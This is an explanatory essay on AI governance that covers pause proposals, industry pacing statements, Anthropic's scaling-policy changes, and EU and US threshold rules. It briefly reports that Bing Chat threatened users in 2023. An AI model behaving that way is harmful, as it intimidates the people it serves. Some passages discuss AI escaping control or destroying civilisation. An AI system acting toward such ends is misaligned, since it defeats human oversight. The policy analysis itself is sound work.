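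Critics questioned both the plan and the motive. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that governments that agreed to a pause would have no way to enforce it on a powerful government that refused. Like Max Hodak, it also warns of the surveillance an effective pause would require. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it does not make them false.

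In a thread quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who opposes a slowdown, suggested a test of whether a leading company means what it says. Under his proposal, the company with the best model would stop using it for frontier AI research and let everyone else use it. He overstated the effect when he said the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, because the second-place company could use the best model to overtake the leader, and would then have to stop too. But his rule would spread power more widely, and Anthropic could adopt its half without waiting for a treaty.

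#### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after news of the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

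Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and the signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes rough figures showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. Dean Ball objects to leaving AI decisions to a few officials, but he signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down if that became necessary. He thought an agreement could start with just the United States and China.

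Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause and found most of it too weak. He welcomed its warning that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's control. But he thought it misleading to say only that a good outcome was "not guaranteed" when experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is below 20% or above 90%. Engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge's safety would close it. He also thought the security measures and oversight the statement mentions would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence.

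Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately vague but defends it because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. He is probably right. But because the wording is vague, the signatories may disagree about when to use the tools, and they will have to settle that before anyone can write a trigger.

In a September letter, state lawmakers called on all the leading AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, without waiting for the federal government, and to let third parties verify it (New York State Assembly, 2026). The lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not see the agreement as a replacement for laws.

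### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a much more detailed proposal that it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the proposal's scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries would first locate their AI chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment and other problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, says the aim is to go as fast as possible without compromising safety.

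This proposal is the closest anyone has come to designing a practical adaptive speed limit for AI. It also includes reasons not to wait too long. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ran into trouble after barely two years. Inspectors would probably miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which might be enough for a secret project to build dangerous AI after a decade or more. Cheaper computing would also eventually let small groups build AI that now requires a huge data centre.

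Two governments that distrust each other would have to agree on when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the project's supplements, proposes to help them by making nearly all AI research public, except model weights and some data. Outside experts could then check the companies' safety claims, and no company would gain much from racing to find a secret method. But secret projects could copy the research. The project's very rough guess is that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak, compared with 14% if researchers lived and worked inside sealed data centres. The plan accepts the leaks because it treats badly designed rules as a bigger concern than secret projects.

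The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks Plan A would still carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he supports it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

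### What happened to Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic had already committed to a conditional pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy had a measurement, a trigger and a condition for resuming, and Anthropic itself was responsible for carrying out the pause.

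Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the commitment with a roadmap of safety goals, published risk reports, external reviews and recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix about competitors.

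The change therefore replaced a duty to stop with duties to plan and disclose. The new duties have had some effect, since they gave METR a public risk report to review and challenge. But disclosure helps only if someone else can act on the information.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics replied that the old policy read as an unconditional promise. One commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant to stop only if its competitors did, it could have written that.

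Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. At that point, Version 3.0 requires the company to pursue the goals in its own roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That requirement does not oblige the company to stop training. Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model, and it chose the date and length of the delay.

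### Would outside enforcement make triggers hold?

Anthropic's record supports the objection that companies weaken or drop their triggers under competition. A company gives up little by promising to stop when the danger is years away. By the time the trigger is close, the company has more customers and investors to lose, and its rivals may be only months behind.

The three-year example shows that a firm may want to break its promise even without rivals. Suppose the firm has promised to follow the adaptive cap, and the second year starts without a warning. Keeping the promise is worth 3.4 to the firm over the remaining two years, but going straight to level 2 is worth 4.9. For society, the same move cuts the expected value from 2.3 to 0.9. The second theorem shows that a government that shares society's interests will want to keep to the cap, but it does not show this for a firm that sets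 its own cap.

Supporters of triggers can reply that triggers have lacked an outside actor with the power to enforce them. Anthropic now takes a similar view, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes giving governments the authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. OpenAI's pause after the Florida motion and the twenty-day withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June are some evidence that outside pressure works. One regulator could also apply the same trigger to every American company at once, so that none fell behind the others by obeying.

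But governments compete too. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted the United States to win. A regulator under a president with that view would face the same temptation as the firm and have to weigh the danger against the country's lead. Stopping all American companies for a few months might be acceptable if it used up only part of their lead over China. A longer halt would require China to be bound by the same trigger, or to see enough danger to stop on its own.

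## How can AI rules be both stable and adaptable?

A law can bind a company more firmly than the company's own promises, but lawmakers have to decide how easy the law should be to change. Stable rules let companies plan. A developer is more likely to spend three years building a testing laboratory if it expects the tests to still be required when the laboratory opens. Stability also makes a government's threats believable and gives lobbyists fewer chances to change the rules, because they would need a new vote rather than just a sympathetic official.

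Officials can update adaptable rules as the technology changes and correct their mistakes. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers, which were far more dangerous. They regard changing rules that target the wrong danger as a normal part of regulation, but add that institutions usually prefer to leave rules alone because agreement was hard to reach.

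Rules must change or they eventually cover the wrong things, but if they are easy to change, they may weaken as soon as they cost somebody money. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, has had both problems.

### How a compute threshold ages

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to do harm across the EU. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Lawmakers had no direct measure of such dangers, so they used training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

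Lawmakers did not intend the number to be permanent. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the law, calls it an initial threshold that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. It does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

According to Genewein and colleagues, each year better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, while better hardware and greater spending multiply the compute used in the largest training runs by 3.75. The table applies these rates to the three years since negotiators agreed on the number in 2023.

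| What the threshold is for | Equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP after three years |
|---|---|
| Covering every model as capable as those it covered in 2023 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Covering only models as close to the frontier as those it covered in 2023 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |

The two answers differ by a factor of about 1,400, and keeping the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP achieves neither aim. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Raising it makes sense if society has already adapted to what older models can do. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a deadly virus, the threshold should fall. But dozens of models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so a threshold below that would cover far more models than a small office could examine.

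New training methods cause a different problem by making compute a worse guide to ability. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that used 37 billion parameters at a time and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason added little to that total.

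The threshold also counts only compute used before a model's release. A model can become more capable without more training by using more compute on each answer. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) therefore considers rules based on training scale alone incomplete. A company can also train a small model on a large one's answers. *Recital 111* counts the compute used to produce those answers, but does not mention the compute used to train the large model.

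The Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the criteria it must consider, such as the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. This helps with models like R1, but developers cannot predict the Commission's judgment as easily as they can count operations. Designating models this way also takes skilled staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

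Dean Ball would regulate companies instead of models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and that a fixed threshold eventually covers small firms that may be unable to comply. California's frontier AI law of 2025 partly takes this approach. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but reserves its heaviest duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A revenue test does not become outdated as algorithms improve, but it can miss well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

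### Changing the number

The Commission can change the EU threshold by drafting a delegated act, which does not require a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Effective compute grows about 3.4-fold in six months at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, so the procedure is fast enough to keep the threshold roughly where officials want it.

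But the Commission has been slow to use it. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief governments on a change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among its priorities for that year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. In September the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act still gave 10²⁵. One advantage of waiting was that developers knew which threshold would apply when enforcement began.

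California has made its threshold harder to change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, instead of the 15 days California usually allows. Different rules let states learn from each other, but they also give companies more to track. President Trump has ordered his administration to try to displace state AI laws, so the stability of both laws also depends on the federal government.

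### How a revision became a delay

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems cover AI used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing, and in products such as medical devices. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the detailed technical standards that companies would normally follow to show that they complied.

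The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Many countries were also late to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the rules start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and by set final dates at the latest. This would have matched the rules to companies' ability to follow them, but any company with influence over the standards would have gained by delaying those standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law the EU eventually passed, dropped the readiness condition and used the final dates for everyone: 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028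 for those in products. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules would otherwise have applied.

The delay in effect permanently exempts some systems. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting those rules. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

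The missing standards were a real problem, but other pressures also favoured delay. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which wanted looser rules for American companies. The European External Action Service's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the change as part of a much wider programme to simplify EU law. All three explanations could be partly true.

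Postponing a rule counts as repairing it if the delay fixes whatever made the original date unworkable. Under the amending law, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time, but there is no penalty if they are late again. Revision can also make rules stricter. The same law bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

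### Why a rule that can be loosened may deter no one

Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that bet on a delay were right. That outcome affects what companies do before the next deadline.

Suppose a developer of general-purpose models has a yearly turnover of €1 billion. The Commission could fine it up to €30 million, because the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026)). If complying costs €12 million and the company expects the maximum fine for breaking the rule, complying saves money only if the rule has more than a 40% chance of taking effect. A company that has just seen one set of rules delayed by 16 months might estimate a lower chance.

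These expectations can fulfil themselves. If most companies prepare for a rule, enforcing it on time causes little disruption. If few do, enforcing it might take useful products off the market, so the government postpones it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977 with the example of houses on a flood plain. A government may say it will never build flood defences there, to discourage people from moving in. But once enough people live there, it will build the defences, and people who foresee this will move in anyway.

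Making a rule harder to change only partly solves the problem. The starting date for the high-risk rules was written into the AI Act itself, and the EU changed it anyway. If everyone can see that a rule will be impossible to enforce, making it rigid doesn't make it more believable. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit needs no advance commitment, but only because the government in their model never wants to depart from it. Real governments also want investment, campaign support and a lead over their rivals, which can give them reasons to depart from it.

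A government can make AI rules harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, it could let a regulator tighten a limit within days but require a public hearing and a vote to relax it. This would make the limit a more credible deterrent, but unnecessary restrictions would last longer. The approach is therefore better suited to preventing irreversible harm than to ordinary consumer protection.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

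In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that AI rules should rest on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers similarly argued that year that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make heavy policy commitments. The worry is that a mistaken early rule may stay in force. But waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this version of Collingridge's dilemma the "evidence dilemma", a term Xavier also uses.

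*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

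They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who benefits from waiting, but it is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous. The warnings about tobacco and climate change proved correct, and people remember them better than false alarms like the one about oxygen on trains.

Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, but see it as a reason not to delay process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

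A crude compute threshold is easier to defend when crossing it has mild consequences. If developers only have to register models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a harmless model leads to some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban on training above that threshold could end a useful project. But a threshold that misses a dangerous model is a problem under either rule, because the government may never learn that it should examine the model.

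California moved in the direction Casper and colleagues recommend. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed the current law, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

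Critics of process rules fear that the information companies disclose will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, the evidence will have persuaded elected lawmakers to act, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They are less convincing about staffing. Documents are useful only if someone reads them, and 36 officials cannot read everything the leading AI companies could send.

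How much evidence a government needs before it regulates also depends on how quickly it can correct a bad rule. Suppose leaving a dangerous system unregulated would do 100 units of harm to society, and an unnecessary rule does 10 units for each year it lasts. If correcting the rule takes five years, acting early makes sense only if the chance that the system is dangerous is above 50/150, or 33%. If correcting it takes one year, the threshold falls to 10/110, or 9%. People who want governments to act on weak evidence therefore have a strong reason to support rules that are easy to correct.

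### Tools that combine the two

Lawmakers have several ways to keep one part of a law fixed while letting another part change. Two of these are sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and emergency powers that expire. AI law has few examples of either, so the table's examples of both come from other fields.

| Tool | Example | What stays stable | How it can fail |
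|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, revisable technical duties | The EU can drop some AI duties for regulated products, but only if overall protection does not fall | The level of protection | Officials may disagree about how to measure protection |
| Scheduled review | California's yearly recommendations on its definitions | The rule between reviews | Lawmakers may ignore the advice |
| Sunset clause | The US ban on assault weapons, 1994–2004 | The rule until a known date | The rule may end while people still need it |
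| Delegated power | The Commission's power to change the 10²⁵ threshold | The rest of the law | Officials may not use it |
| Expiring emergency power | British emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days | Ordinary law | Governments may keep renewing it |

The first example is a condition in the 2026 amendment: the Commission can limit a duty only where other EU product law already gives equal or better protection (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This lets officials remove duplicate paperwork without reopening the argument about how safe a product should be. This condition would be harder to apply to the most advanced AI, because there is no agreed measure of how much protection a given safeguard provides.

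Reviews have to be frequent enough to keep up with the technology. If effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, it will grow that much between California's annual reviews and roughly 16,000-fold between the EU's full evaluations of the AI Act, which will take place every four years. Xavier suggests reviewing government AI controls every three or six months, but companies could not plan far ahead if their duties might change that often.

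One answer is to announce changes in advance. Many countries use a published formula to raise tax thresholds with inflation. A compute threshold could likewise fall by two thirds each year to keep pace with better algorithms, unless officials published evidence for a different rate. Companies could then plan around the changes. The formula would still need occasional correction, because a new method like the one behind R1 can make several years of planned adjustments out of date at once.

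An expiry date does not guarantee that a measure will end. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. American law ends such emergencies after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents were still renewing this one in 2025. The Commission's power to amend the AI threshold lasts five years, but it will probably continue because it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also withdraw the power at any time.

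What happens when nobody acts therefore matters at least as much as the date. If a rule ends by default, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, while its opponents only have to cause a deadlock. Ending by default is a useful safeguard for a freeze or an emergency power. For a duty to report serious accidents, it would give companies a date to aim their lobbying at, so automatic renewal with a scheduled review makes more sense.
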